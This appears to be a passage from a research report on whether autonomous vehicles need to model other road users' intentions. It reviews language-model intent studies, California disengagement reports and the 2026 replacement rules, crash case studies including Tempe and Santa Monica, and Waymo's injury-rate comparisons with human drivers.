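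The results are compatible. Dauner's team compared very different planners, while Baniodeh's team varied little except the scale of a single design. A network's better forecasting scores will probably carry over to its driving if they come from learning more about traffic, but probably not if they come from a shortcut in the test. Two of Waymo's three kinds of failure also measure how far the car departs from the human driver's progress, so we would expect a better imitator to do well. Baniodeh's study compares forecasters of different sizes, so it doesn't show whether a separate estimate of intention would have made any of them drive better.

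### Language models that infer intention

A language model can estimate intention from a description of the scene. In *VLM-VPI*, a vision model describes a single camera image in words. A second model uses this description, along with a record of everyone's movement and six worked examples from real Toronto streets, to predict whether the pedestrian will yield. If so, the car continues; otherwise it brakes, with wider margins for children and older people.

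In 112 simulated encounters, the system judged correctly 92.3 per cent of the time, compared with 78.4 per cent for a rule based on distance and speed. Without the worked examples, the language model was right 83.9 per cent of the time with movement alone, 82.8 per cent with the image alone and 88.4 per cent with both, so the image helped. But even the full system was right in only ten of the 14 most ambiguous encounters. On 24 clips of real pedestrians it was right 21 times, and it wrongly predicted that two of the 12 people who crossed would wait.

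In 200 simulated closed-loop encounters, the car came within two seconds of a collision in 124 with the rule and 33 with the full system, and the average time to get through the junction fell from 13.5 to 11.8 seconds. But the two systems also braked differently, which may explain some of the improvement. The rule braked at full force once the pedestrian was within 9.35 metres, while the full system braked in stages.

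Another of the team's experiments shows the effect of braking. With the same estimates of intention, widening the margins reduced these close calls from 10 to 4 in 60 encounters with children, and from 11 to 5 in 60 with older people. To measure the value of inferring intention, the researchers would have had to keep the braking the same and change only the estimates.

The models also had more time to answer in the simulation than they would on the road, because the simulator moves in fixed steps and can pause until they respond. The car consults them when it is less than 15 metres from the pedestrian, a distance it covers in 1.8 seconds at 30 km/h. Waymo says that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and, on their own, too poor at judging space. Its cars use them for hints while a faster system drives.

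*Self-Driving Negotiator* (Kumar, 2026) tests language models on intention more directly. The model reads a description of the traffic every half-second of simulated time and chooses what its car should do. The scenarios involve a driver at a T-junction who may or may not give way, a pedestrian who may be crossing or only pretending to, and a driver who may or may not make room for a merge. The other person's plan is hidden from the model, and no single action works every time.

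Six language models each attempted every scenario 200 times. The best, Qwen3 30B, succeeded in 68 per cent of attempts on average, while a car that always went ahead succeeded in 58 per cent. DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded in 98 per cent of attempts at the junction but only 17 per cent with the pedestrian, mostly because it waited until time ran out. At the junction, Mistral Small chose correctly 92 per cent of the time but succeeded in only 58 per cent of attempts, so recognising an intention is evidently a different skill from acting on it at the right moment. In the merge, all six models did worse than the car that always went ahead.

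In a harder version of the junction, the other driver brakes as if to give way, then drives on as soon as the model's car moves. Qwen's success rate fell from 90 to 40 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash still succeeded almost every time, apparently because it waited until the other car had stopped.

All six models were small or had newer successors, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do. More importantly, a short set of hand-written rules succeeded in at least 89 per cent of attempts in every scenario. Under these rules, the car creeps forward, watches what the other car does, and slows down and merges behind a driver who isn't making room. A program can therefore pass the benchmark, which Kumar presents as a test of theory of mind, by responding to behaviour and waiting for the other person to commit. The scenarios are also text-only, and each has one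 other road user with one of two plans.

Some evidence suggests that stating a person's mental state explicitly helps a language model. *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied passengers rather than other road users. Its model chose the right driving style for a passenger 81 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 85 per cent when it first wrote down the passenger's goal, urgency and mood, a difference of about ten cases in 240.

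### Does a movement forecaster already contain intentions?

A network trained only on movement can still learn a good deal about intention, because people's goals affect how they move. If people who walk quickly towards a bus usually cross the road to reach it, a network that predicts well will assign a high probability to paths that cross. Engineers can estimate the probability of crossing by adding up the probabilities of the predicted paths that enter the road.

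That probability leaves out why people cross, which matters when the car does something new. Suppose 30 per cent of the people at a certain kerb cross in front of a car that holds its speed. Perhaps only those 30 per cent want to cross, or perhaps 60 per cent do and half of them wait for the car to pass. If the car brakes and everyone who wants to cross does, 30 per cent will cross in the first case and 60 per cent in the second. A network trained on many examples of cars braking there can learn the right number directly. A model that represents people's goals could infer it even if no car had ever braked there, by also counting the people who cross once the car has gone.

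Researchers could test whether a network represents goals in this sense. They would use a probe to find the pattern in the network's activations that marks pedestrians who are about to cross. Then they would add this pattern to the network's representation of a simulated pedestrian who was going to wait, and put a parked van in the pedestrian's way. If the pattern represents a goal, the network should predict that the pedestrian will walk round the van to the other side of the road. If it represents only how pedestrians usually move when they cross, the predicted path might bend towards the road and run into the van.

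MotionLM receives only people's movements and their surroundings, so training can't teach it to distinguish a pedestrian who is watching the car from one who is reading a message if their positions and movements are the same. Giving the network images of the pedestrians would fix this without an explicit model of intention.

### What happens in rare situations?

Learned forecasts are likely to be worst where recordings are scarce. *VLM-VPI* cites a 2021 study in which systems that predicted crossing from movement performed 25 to 40 per cent worse when researchers moved them to another region. They had apparently learned local habits, such as how readily drivers give way. An explicit intention variable wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because a planner that infers that someone wants to cross still has to account for whether people there wait for cars to stop.

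Waymo's response is partly to simulate encounters that its fleet has rarely or never had, so that the car can learn from them. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator that can start from a real event, such as a vehicle driving the wrong way, and continue it with artificial camera and lidar images. But the simulated people need to react as real people would, or the car will learn to rely on reactions that it won't get on the street.

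Waymo also uses explicit inference for some rare scenes. Its example is a police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision. The company says its software has to interpret the officer's signals in context, and it uses the vision-language model to do this. A car already stopped at the scene can wait a few seconds for the answer, but if a child runs into the road, the car has to rely on its faster forecasts and its brakes.

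## What do disengagement reports say about misread road users?

Test drivers take control when a self-driving car seems to be getting something wrong, so they can sometimes see it misjudge people on real streets. Simulations can't show how often that happens. California collected companies' reports of these takeovers from 2014 until 2026, and several groups of researchers have used them to work out what goes wrong most often.

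### What companies had to report

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode because of a detected failure in the technology or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. Each year, every company sent the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a list of its disengagements, with the type of road, who initiated each one and a plain-language description of the cause. The company also reported how many miles each car had driven in autonomous mode.

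The form had no list of causes to choose from, and companies decided for themselves when safety had required a takeover. Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) note in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* that each company had its own definition of a reportable event. Waymo, for example, simulates what would have happened if the driver hadn't taken over, and doesn't report the event if nothing bad would have happened. The rule also covered only testing, so Waymo's paid robotaxi service did not have to report disengagements.

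### The federal study

In a study for the US Department of Transportation, Khan and colleagues analysed 8,216 reports from 2022 and 6,562 from 2023. Companies reused the same sentences so often that there were only 238 distinct descriptions in 2022 and 304 in 2023. The researchers read each one, assigned it to a category and counted how many reports used it.

Among reports with a known cause, prediction was the largest category over the two years, at 24 per cent. Planning accounted for 21 per cent, perception and system faults (hardware and software) for 17 per cent each, control for 11 per cent, and localization, or working out where the car is, for 9 per cent. Only 1 per cent of these reports gave a cause outside the car's technology, such as another driver's illegal manoeuvre.

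The most common single cause was a wrong estimate of another road user's behaviour or path. It was the only cause in the prediction category, so it accounted for the category's entire 24 per cent. Khan and colleagues split every other category into several causes, and the largest of these was inaccurate detection of objects, at 12 per cent.

These figures seem to support the view that cars need better models of people. But they change a great deal if we count each distinct description once instead of counting every report:

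| Category | Reports, 2022 | Reports, 2023 | Distinct descriptions, 2022 | Distinct descriptions, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 19% | 31% | 10% | 11% |
| Planning | 30% | 9% | 29% | 18% |
| Perception | 21% | 12% | 19% | 12% |
| System | 11% | 24% | 8% | 18% |
| Control | 6% | 17% | 11% | 28% |
| Localization | 11% | 6% | 4% | 3% |
| Outside the car's technology | 2% | 1% | 18% | 6% |

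Most of the difference in prediction errors comes from Apple, which was testing self-driving cars at the time. Apple filed 73 per cent of all reports in 2022 and 49 per cent in 2023. Khan and colleagues classed 25 per cent of Apple's reports as prediction errors in 2022 and 60 per cent in 2023. That is roughly 1,500 and 1,900 reports, or about 97 per cent of all prediction errors in each year. Prediction errors made up about 2 per cent of the other companies' combined reports. They made up about half of the reports from Zoox, a robotaxi company, but Zoox filed only 25 reports in two years.

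Apple's share for prediction rose, while its share for planning fell from 32 to 8 per cent. Its cars may have got better at planning and worse at prediction, but a change of wording could have had the same effect. Khan and colleagues found that safety drivers wrote their descriptions using company prompts, some of which changed between the two years. Across all companies, reports of failures to give way to another road user, which count as planning errors, fell from 1,003 to 73. A car may fail to give way because it wrongly predicts that the other driver will slow down, so the same event could be labelled a planning error or a prediction error.

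*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) used software to group the 2023 reports by their wording and attributed 1,926 of them to incorrect predictions that led to a poor motion plan. Ward concluded that fully autonomous cars are still far from ready to share the road with human drivers. But 1,926 is almost exactly the number of prediction errors that Khan and colleagues found in Apple's reports alone. Both studies were probably counting the same stock phrase in Apple's reports, so neither does much to confirm the other.

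Counting distinct descriptions isn't a good measure either, because it gives the most weight to companies that vary their wording. Bosch, which first filed in 2023, supplied 45 per cent of that year's distinct descriptions. Most of Bosch's descriptions were about control, which made control the largest category.

Human drivers also initiated 86 per cent of the disengagements, often as a precaution, since their employers told them to take over if they had any doubt. So a report may reflect a driver's worry about what the car was going to do, even if the car would have coped. If a driver brakes because a cyclist wobbles, for example, the software may have predicted the wobble and been about to brake too. Readers of the public report can't check this, though an engineer could do so using the car's logs.

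### Earlier classifications

Khan and colleagues also summarise a 2020 study by Boggs, Arvin and Khattak of the reports from September 2014 to November 2018. Those reports contained 159,840 disengagements, but about 147,000 came from two companies that described every driver takeover in the same words, so Boggs's team excluded both. Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, name the companies as Apple and Uber and also excluded them. If Khan and colleagues had excluded Apple too, prediction would have been one of their smallest categories.

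After further exclusions, Boggs's team attributed 35 per cent of the remaining 5,731 disengagements to planning, 26 per cent to hardware and software, 21 per cent to perception, 12 per cent to the environment and other road users, and 7 per cent to control. They had no category for prediction, so they may have counted many wrong forecasts as planning errors. The 12 per cent also includes disengagements caused by weather, roadworks and debris.

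Zhang and colleagues had no prediction category either. They classified 9,511 disengagements from 2014 to 2020 and put 16 per cent in a category for the test driver, which covered discomfort and precautionary takeovers. Other drivers and vehicles accounted for less than 4 per cent. Khan and colleagues also describe a study of the 2021 reports that counted wrong forecasts of people's paths, missed objects and incorrect maps together as errors in the car's model of the world. That group made up half the errors.

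*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) examined 41 disengagements that were followed by a crash. It attributed 19 (46 per cent) to a precaution by the operator and 16 (39 per cent) to a reckless road user. Three followed an unwanted movement by the car, two were planned and one was an operator's mistake. It attributed none to a fault in perception, hardware or software.

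This looks very different from Khan's finding that only 1 per cent of disengagements had a cause outside the car's technology, but crashes are an unusual sample. Song and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that only one disengagement in 178 led to a crash. They also relied on accounts from the companies, which have an interest in blaming the other driver. Even if the other driver was reckless, the car may also have made a prediction error, because good drivers anticipate some reckless behaviour. Some of the 41 disengagements didn't appear in the annual disengagement reports.

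The categories differ partly because the researchers were asking different questions. Suppose a van pulls out without indicating and the test driver brakes. Researchers could accurately describe this event in at least three ways. One studying which part of the software failed might call it a prediction error, one studying what happened on the road might blame the van driver, and one studying trust might record a precautionary takeover.

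Short descriptions are also hard to classify, even with one fixed set of categories. Khan and colleagues gave a language model, Gemini Pro, examples from 2022 and had it classify the 2023 reports. Its classifications matched the human researchers' for about 95 per cent of the reports, but for only 74 to 78 per cent of the distinct descriptions. The first figure is higher mostly because companies often repeated the descriptions that the model classified correctly.

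### Why a wrong prediction may not be a misread intention

A company could describe many different mistakes as an incorrect prediction. Suppose the car fails to predict when our pedestrian at the kerb will be in its path. It may have misread their intention and predicted that they would wait. Or it may have correctly predicted that they would cross but not that they would run, measured their speed wrongly, or failed to allow for the effect of its own braking on their decision. Only the first of these is clearly a mistake about what the pedestrian wanted.

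Many of the wrong predictions may not have involved pedestrians. In 2023, about three-quarters of reported disengagements happened on freeways, interstates, expressways and highways, where the car mostly has to predict other vehicles. Khan and colleagues say they had to infer interactions with other road users from the descriptions.

Companies may also report misread intentions under other categories. If a car wrongly expects a cyclist to stop, it may pull out in front of them, which the company could report as a failure to give way, or brake late, which it could report as a control problem. So the share of disengagements caused by misread intentions could be higher or lower than the share attributed to prediction.

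The reports are even less informative about delay, where the case for modelling intentions is strongest, because companies had to report only takeovers that were needed for safety. If a test driver had taken over just to get the car moving after it misread the family in Brown's video, the company would not have had to report it.

The reports also don't show what would have prevented a disengagement. If a driver took over because the car was about to cut in front of someone, a better forecast might have helped, but so might a rule that required a larger gap. To compare the two, researchers would need to know what the car predicted, what the other person did and how much room the car left the other person.

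### Miles per disengagement

Journalists and campaigners often rank companies by dividing each one's test miles by its disengagements. *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, does this with the reports for 2025. Nuro, which was preparing a robotaxi service with Uber, drove 157,561 miles with 244 disengagements, or 646 miles per disengagement. Waymo averaged 19,234 miles and Zoox 60,682. Consumer Watchdog called it frightening that Uber would use Nuro's technology after such results.

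By the same measure, Zoox's cars were three times as good as Waymo's, but the companies counted different things. Suppose two companies have identical cars, and the drivers at each take over 100 times in 100,000 miles. One reports every takeover and averages 1,000 miles per disengagement. The other simulates what would have happened without each takeover, reports only the five that prevented something bad, and averages 20,000, which makes its cars look 20 times as good.

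Disengagement rates also depend on where and why a company tests. A company will have more disengagements if it tests on crowded streets or tries out unfinished software, both of which are good reasons to have a test driver. Nuro's average distance between disengagements fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025. That could mean its cars got worse, their routes got harder or its drivers became more careful. If regulators or investors judged companies by this number, companies would have a reason to discourage drivers from taking over, which would make testing more dangerous.

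When the California DMV released the 2025 figures, it warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

### What replaced the reports

California abolished disengagement reports in new regulations that took effect on 28 April 2026. The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It also says companies had to report any deactivation of the autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones. That description is broader than the old rule's definition, so it's not surprising that companies interpreted the rule differently.

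Companies now report three kinds of event instead, along with crashes and miles driven. The definitions are in a background paper for state legislators, the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026):

- A system failure is a malfunction that prevents the car from reliably doing its part of the driving. In testing, companies report each time a test driver takes over because of one.
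- An immobilization is when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until somebody retrieves it or drives it, either on the spot or remotely.
- A braking event is when a car in autonomous mode brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres a second (11 km/h), on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

The reports of system failures will probably contain less information about misread road users than the old reports did. A car may wrongly predict that a pedestrian will wait even though every component is working as designed. If companies read the definition of a system failure as excluding such errors, most of what Khan and colleagues classed as prediction errors will no longer be reported.

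Braking events are more promising because a physical threshold, rather than each company's judgement, determines what counts. Companies also have to say what type of object appeared to trigger the braking. If they reported miles by type of road too, researchers could compare how often different companies' cars brake hard for pedestrians in similar places. A car that predicts people well should be able to brake early and gently, so frequent hard braking might indicate poor prediction.

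It would be only a rough sign, however. A car has to brake hard for a child who runs out from behind a van, however well it predicts people. A slower car would need to brake hard less often even if its predictions were no better, and a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian produces no braking event. The 35 mph threshold also excludes many of the streets where drivers and pedestrians negotiate. If the street in our kerb example had a limit of 50 km/h (31 mph), hard braking there would not count. Companies also report these events only for testing, so the reports again leave out the paid robotaxi service.

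The DMV had also proposed that companies applying to modify a driverless testing permit should describe what caused each braking event. It dropped this because collecting and reviewing the descriptions by hand would have burdened companies. The descriptions might have shown whether the car had misjudged someone.

Immobilization reports do cover paid services, and they provide some evidence about whether the cars keep moving. Companies have to report how long the car was stopped, what they tried before sending someone to drive it, and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle. But a car that hesitates and then moves off by itself doesn't count as immobilized. During the San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California Assembly. Many of those stops might not count as immobilizations, because the cars eventually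 completed their trips. Companies also don't have to report whether a car stopped because it couldn't predict what people would do.

Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September, according to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). The DMV does not appear to have published any of them by early December.

The DMV can also ask a company for details of a particular incident, which may be more useful than the routine counts. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that when the DMV banned Waymo's cars from California's freeways in November 2026, it cited specific occasions when they had driven into active construction zones. If the DMV also obtained a car's forecasts from the seconds before an incident involving a pedestrian or another driver, it could check whether the car had misjudged what that person would do, and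 whether the car could have stopped in time anyway.

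## What do crashes and the safety record show?

Some official crash reports describe what a car's software predicted in the seconds before impact. We can then ask whether the car failed to detect something, predicted its movement wrongly or misread what a person meant to do.

### Misjudging another driver

The crash behind the *Slate* essay on theory of mind happened in Mountain View, California, in February 2016. A Google test car was preparing to turn right from a wide lane when sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way. It waited, then moved back towards the middle of the lane at less than 2 mph. A city bus was approaching from behind at about 15 mph. Google's software had detected the bus and predicted that it would slow down or stop. The bus kept going, and the car ran into its side. Nobody needed hospital treatment.

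The car detected the bus but wrongly predicted that its driver would give way. The human test driver had seen the bus in the mirror and made the same mistake, so in this case a person's theory of mind did no better. Google then changed its software to predict that buses and other large vehicles will give way less often than smaller ones. This prediction relies on a statistical pattern about types of vehicle and doesn't require a model of any particular bus driver. A rule against pulling out until the bus had passed would also have prevented the crash, and would have delayed the car by a few seconds.

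A crash involving a robotaxi from Cruise, a company backed by General Motors, is a clearer example of software wrongly predicting what a driver would do. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) describes a driverless car turning left across oncoming traffic on 3 June 2022. Another vehicle was approaching at about 40 mph, where the limit was 25 mph, in a lane for buses and right turns only. The software predicted that this vehicle would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, so the Cruise car braked hard in the middle of its turn. The other driver went straight on and hit the right rear side of the Cruise car. According to Gizmodo's *Cruise Recalled 80 Vehicles Following Software-Related Crash*, the crash reportedly injured two people.

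The software was wrong about which way the driver meant to go. It reasonably predicted a right turn, because drivers in a right-turn lane are supposed to turn right. But the vehicle's speed was evidence against a right turn. Taking a bend with a radius of 15 metres at 40 mph requires a sideways acceleration of about 21 m/s², roughly twice what ordinary tyres can provide, so the driver would have had to brake hard before turning. If the software had weighted this limit heavily enough, its prediction would have been much less certain.

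Worst-case planning might also have helped. RSS would have required the car to allow for every route the other driver might take, and Pek's system would not have let it plan to stop inside the junction. Either would probably have made the car wait before turning, if the speeding vehicle was already in view.

The police report found the other driver most at fault. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the company filed the recall because NHTSA suggested it as a way to inform the public. Cruise said this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. It also said its next software release, which better predicted what other road users would do, would have chosen a path that avoided the crash. Better prediction was therefore one way to prevent the crash, though not the only one.

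### Misjudging how a vehicle moves

Cruise had another crash on 23 March 2023, when one of its driverless cars ran into the back of a two-section articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's explanation, quoted by InsideEVs, the car detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop, but the rear section then hid the front one. When the bus slowed, Cruise said, the software kept predicting the whole bus's movement from what it expected the hidden front section to do. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report, and Cruise recalled 300 vehicles.

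This was a forecasting error that had little to do with the bus driver's intention. The car was directly behind a large object that was slowing down. The RSS formula for a safe following distance requires only the gap and the two speeds, so a check using the measured speed of the bus's rear section would have made the car brake earlier. The more elaborate model, which represented the bus as two connected parts, did worse because the software relied on predictions about the part it couldn't detect.

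In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, at an angle, so that it stuck out into another lane. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because of a persistent mismatch between the direction it faced and the direction it moved. Waymo later recalled the software in 444 vehicles. The crashes caused minor damage and no injuries.

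Nobody was driving the pickup, so there was no driver's intention to misread. The constant-velocity rule, which assumes an object will repeat its last movement, would probably have made a better forecast because it ignores which way the object is facing. A human driver would have recognised that the pickup was being towed and known that it must follow the truck in front. That takes knowledge about towing, but not about anyone's beliefs or goals beyond the tow-truck driver's route.

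### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at about 44 mph. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car's software tracked her until the collision but never correctly predicted her path.

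The software first classified Herzberg as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and as a cyclist. Each time it changed the classification, it stopped using her earlier positions and had to predict her path from the typical goal of the new category. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal could be to continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

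Even if the software had correctly classified her as a pedestrian, it would not have given her an explicit goal. It gave those only to pedestrians near a crosswalk, and the nearest one was 380 feet away. It could still have predicted that she would cross, but only from her speed, and only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

So Uber's software had a simple model of goals, and it made the forecast worse. Herzberg was already walking across the road, so a rule that projected her last measured movement forward should have predicted the collision seconds in advance, however the software classified her. Braking at 7 m/s², the most Uber allowed its software, the car needed about 28 metres to stop from 44 mph. At that speed it would have covered 28 metres in about 1.4 seconds, so even a forecast three seconds before impact would have left enough room to stop.

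The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid the collision by braking within its limits. Braking could still have reduced the speed of the impact, but Uber had programmed the car to suppress emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over, and not to brake at full force just to make a crash less severe. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. The operator was looking down at a phone streaming a television show, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

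Uber said it had suppressed the braking because it worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake hard for a hazard that didn't exist. Poor forecasts had made emergency braking a nuisance, and Uber responded by weakening the protection it gave. This makes safety harder to separate from progress, because better forecasts can improve safety indirectly by making it practical to leave a strict safety check on.

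The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber's safety culture and its decision to use one operator per car instead of two. Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when the object's classification changes, and to brake as hard as it can even when a collision is unavoidable. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber made many changes at once, so its claim doesn't show which mattered most. But neither keeping an object's history nor braking harder required the car to infer what Herzberg wanted or believed.

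### Would a person have done better?

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said its car detected the child as soon as they began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact. The child had minor injuries.

Waymo also said that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. It based this on a model called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), which represents a sober driver who is always looking in the right direction. The model estimates when events begin to contradict what such a driver would expect, how long the driver takes to respond, and how the driver then brakes or swerves. Waymo's researchers based the response times on recordings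 of people in real crashes and near misses.

The NIEON model represents an attentive, unimpaired driver, a much stricter standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired, drunk or looking at a phone. In 2022, Waymo's researchers simulated real fatal crashes, replacing the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake with either the model or Waymo's software. The model avoided 62.5 per cent of the crashes and the software avoided 75 per cent. The gap is modest and the sample is small, but the results suggest that quick and constant attention would prevent many deaths even without better insight into other people.

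The Santa Monica comparison gives the human driver the same speed as the Waymo car at the moment the child appears. It therefore tests reactions, but not the most important question, which is whether a careful driver would already have slowed down. Such a driver might have done so after seeing children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars outside a school. If the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph, the same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car that started at 15 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for the place and time of day.

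A car cannot infer the intentions of a hidden child, but driving more slowly near the school would have helped. A learned planner might pick up the habit of slowing down there from the way people drive.

In June 2026 Waymo introduced another virtual human driver, ReD. *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* (Dent, 2026) reports that the company compared it to a crash dummy for behaviour. ReD stands in for a driver's actions before a crash, as an ordinary dummy stands in for a person's body during one. As with NIEON, what we can learn from comparing a robotaxi with ReD will depend on how careful the simulated driver is and how long before the crash the simulation begins. A simulation of the Santa Monica crash that began 30 seconds earlier could also test whether a person would have approached the school more slowly.

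### Waymo's injury record

Individual crashes can show how a car fails but not how often. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates that human drivers driving the same distance in the same places would have had about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Its cars had about three, or 95 per cent fewer. They also had 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused any injury.

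The difference varies with the type of crash:

| Type of crash causing any injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

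These figures cover every crash in which the Waymo car made contact with something, whoever was at fault. Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that NHTSA requires of all companies with automated cars. For human drivers, it uses police records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.

Waymo then adjusts the human rate for where its cars drive, since busy streets have more crashes. Suppose human drivers in a city have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and drive a fifth of their miles downtown. Their average is 2.8. If Waymo's cars drive four-fifths of their miles downtown, they should be compared with a human rate of 5.2. The adjustment matters because rates differ widely even between cities. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million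 miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

Waymo counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two human drivers travel 100 miles each and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and then collides with somebody has the same record as either driver. Comparing that record with one crash per 200 miles would make the robotaxi look twice as dangerous as it is.

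Based on a federal estimate, Waymo also assumes that people don't report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, and raises the human crash rate to match. Without this correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo doesn't make this correction for serious injuries, so the 95 per cent figure is unaffected.

Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published an earlier version of the comparison in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, when the cars had driven 56.7 million miles. They found 92 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer at intersections, almost the same as the latest figures. Nearly four-fifths of the current total mileage came after that study, including the period when Waymo made its cars more assertive. The similarity of the figures is mildly reassuring about that change, though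 a comparison at the same intersections would be better evidence.

### How fair is the comparison?

The number of serious crashes is small, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference from human drivers. Waymo's cars had three, and their underlying rate could plausibly be high enough to produce almost nine over the same distance. That would still be about 85 per cent fewer than the 58 expected from human drivers. The same calculation for pedestrians gives a reduction of at least 84 per cent. The count of serious crashes could be slightly too low, because Waymo leaves out any crash for which it can't obtain the police report.

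Safety engineers such as Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University have long argued that robotaxis haven't driven far enough to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. A little more than one person dies per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so about three deaths would be typical over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo accepts that it can't yet draw a statistically significant conclusion about deaths alone, and combines them with serious injuries.

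Another objection is that the human average includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and people in old cars. Waymo cannot compare its crash rate with that of drivers like NIEON, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and paying full attention. The age of the cars seems to matter little. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of newer cars.

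Waymo hasn't adjusted for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. Its cars also sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, although empty cars can still injure pedestrians. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag in any of the vehicles involved were also 82 per cent less common.

There is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than the average driver on the same streets. Waymo's researchers chose the method, but the company publishes the data others need to repeat the calculation. It is less clear how the cars compare with a careful, sober driver. That comparison matters more for judging how good a car could be than for judging whether robotaxis have made these streets safer.

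### Do unexpected stops cause crashes?

Earlier evidence about needless stops raised the worry that a car that can't predict people will brake when the driver behind doesn't expect it. *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots in 970 California Autonomous Vehicle Crash Reports* (Alam, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract information from reports that companies filed between 2014 and March 2026. The largest category was a vehicle running into the back of a stopped AV, with 266 reports (27.4 per cent). Conflicts at intersections made up 18.6 per cent and lane changes or merges 16.1 per cent. Only three reports involved a pedestrian and 14 a cyclist.

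Alam and colleagues suggest that an AV may stop lawfully and cautiously but at a moment that surprises the driver behind. This is plausible, but human drivers also get hit from behind while waiting at traffic lights, and the study has no comparison group of human drivers. The researchers classified 472 crashes by the circumstances of the AV's stop. They labeled only 23 of the stops as being for an obstruction or uncertainty, but they put most of the other crashes in a general category for rear-end crashes, so the number of surprising stops could be much higher.

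The reports are also poor evidence of how the crashes happened. The AV's speed was missing from 76 per cent of reports and the other vehicle's from 88 per cent. Details of the vehicles' movements were inconsistent in 71 per cent, though errors in the software that processed the language model's answers may have caused some of these inconsistencies. The analysis attributed fault to the other road user in 83 per cent of cases, but it relied on the companies' own accounts. A driver who hits a stationary car is also usually at fault in law, even if the car had no good reason to stop.

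Waymo's figures offer a better comparison. Human drivers would be expected to have 169 rear-end crashes. Since each of these involves one car hitting another, they would be hit from behind in about half, or 85. Waymo's cars had 88 rear-end crashes in total. If other drivers hit the Waymo car in nearly all of these, Waymo's cars were hit from behind about as often as human drivers would have been, but almost never hit another car from behind.

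That pattern doesn't suggest that unexpected stops cause many extra injuries. They could still cause some, if Waymo's smoother driving prevents a similar number of other crashes. To find out, researchers would need to know how hard the car braked before each crash, what it was braking for and whether a human driver would have done the same.

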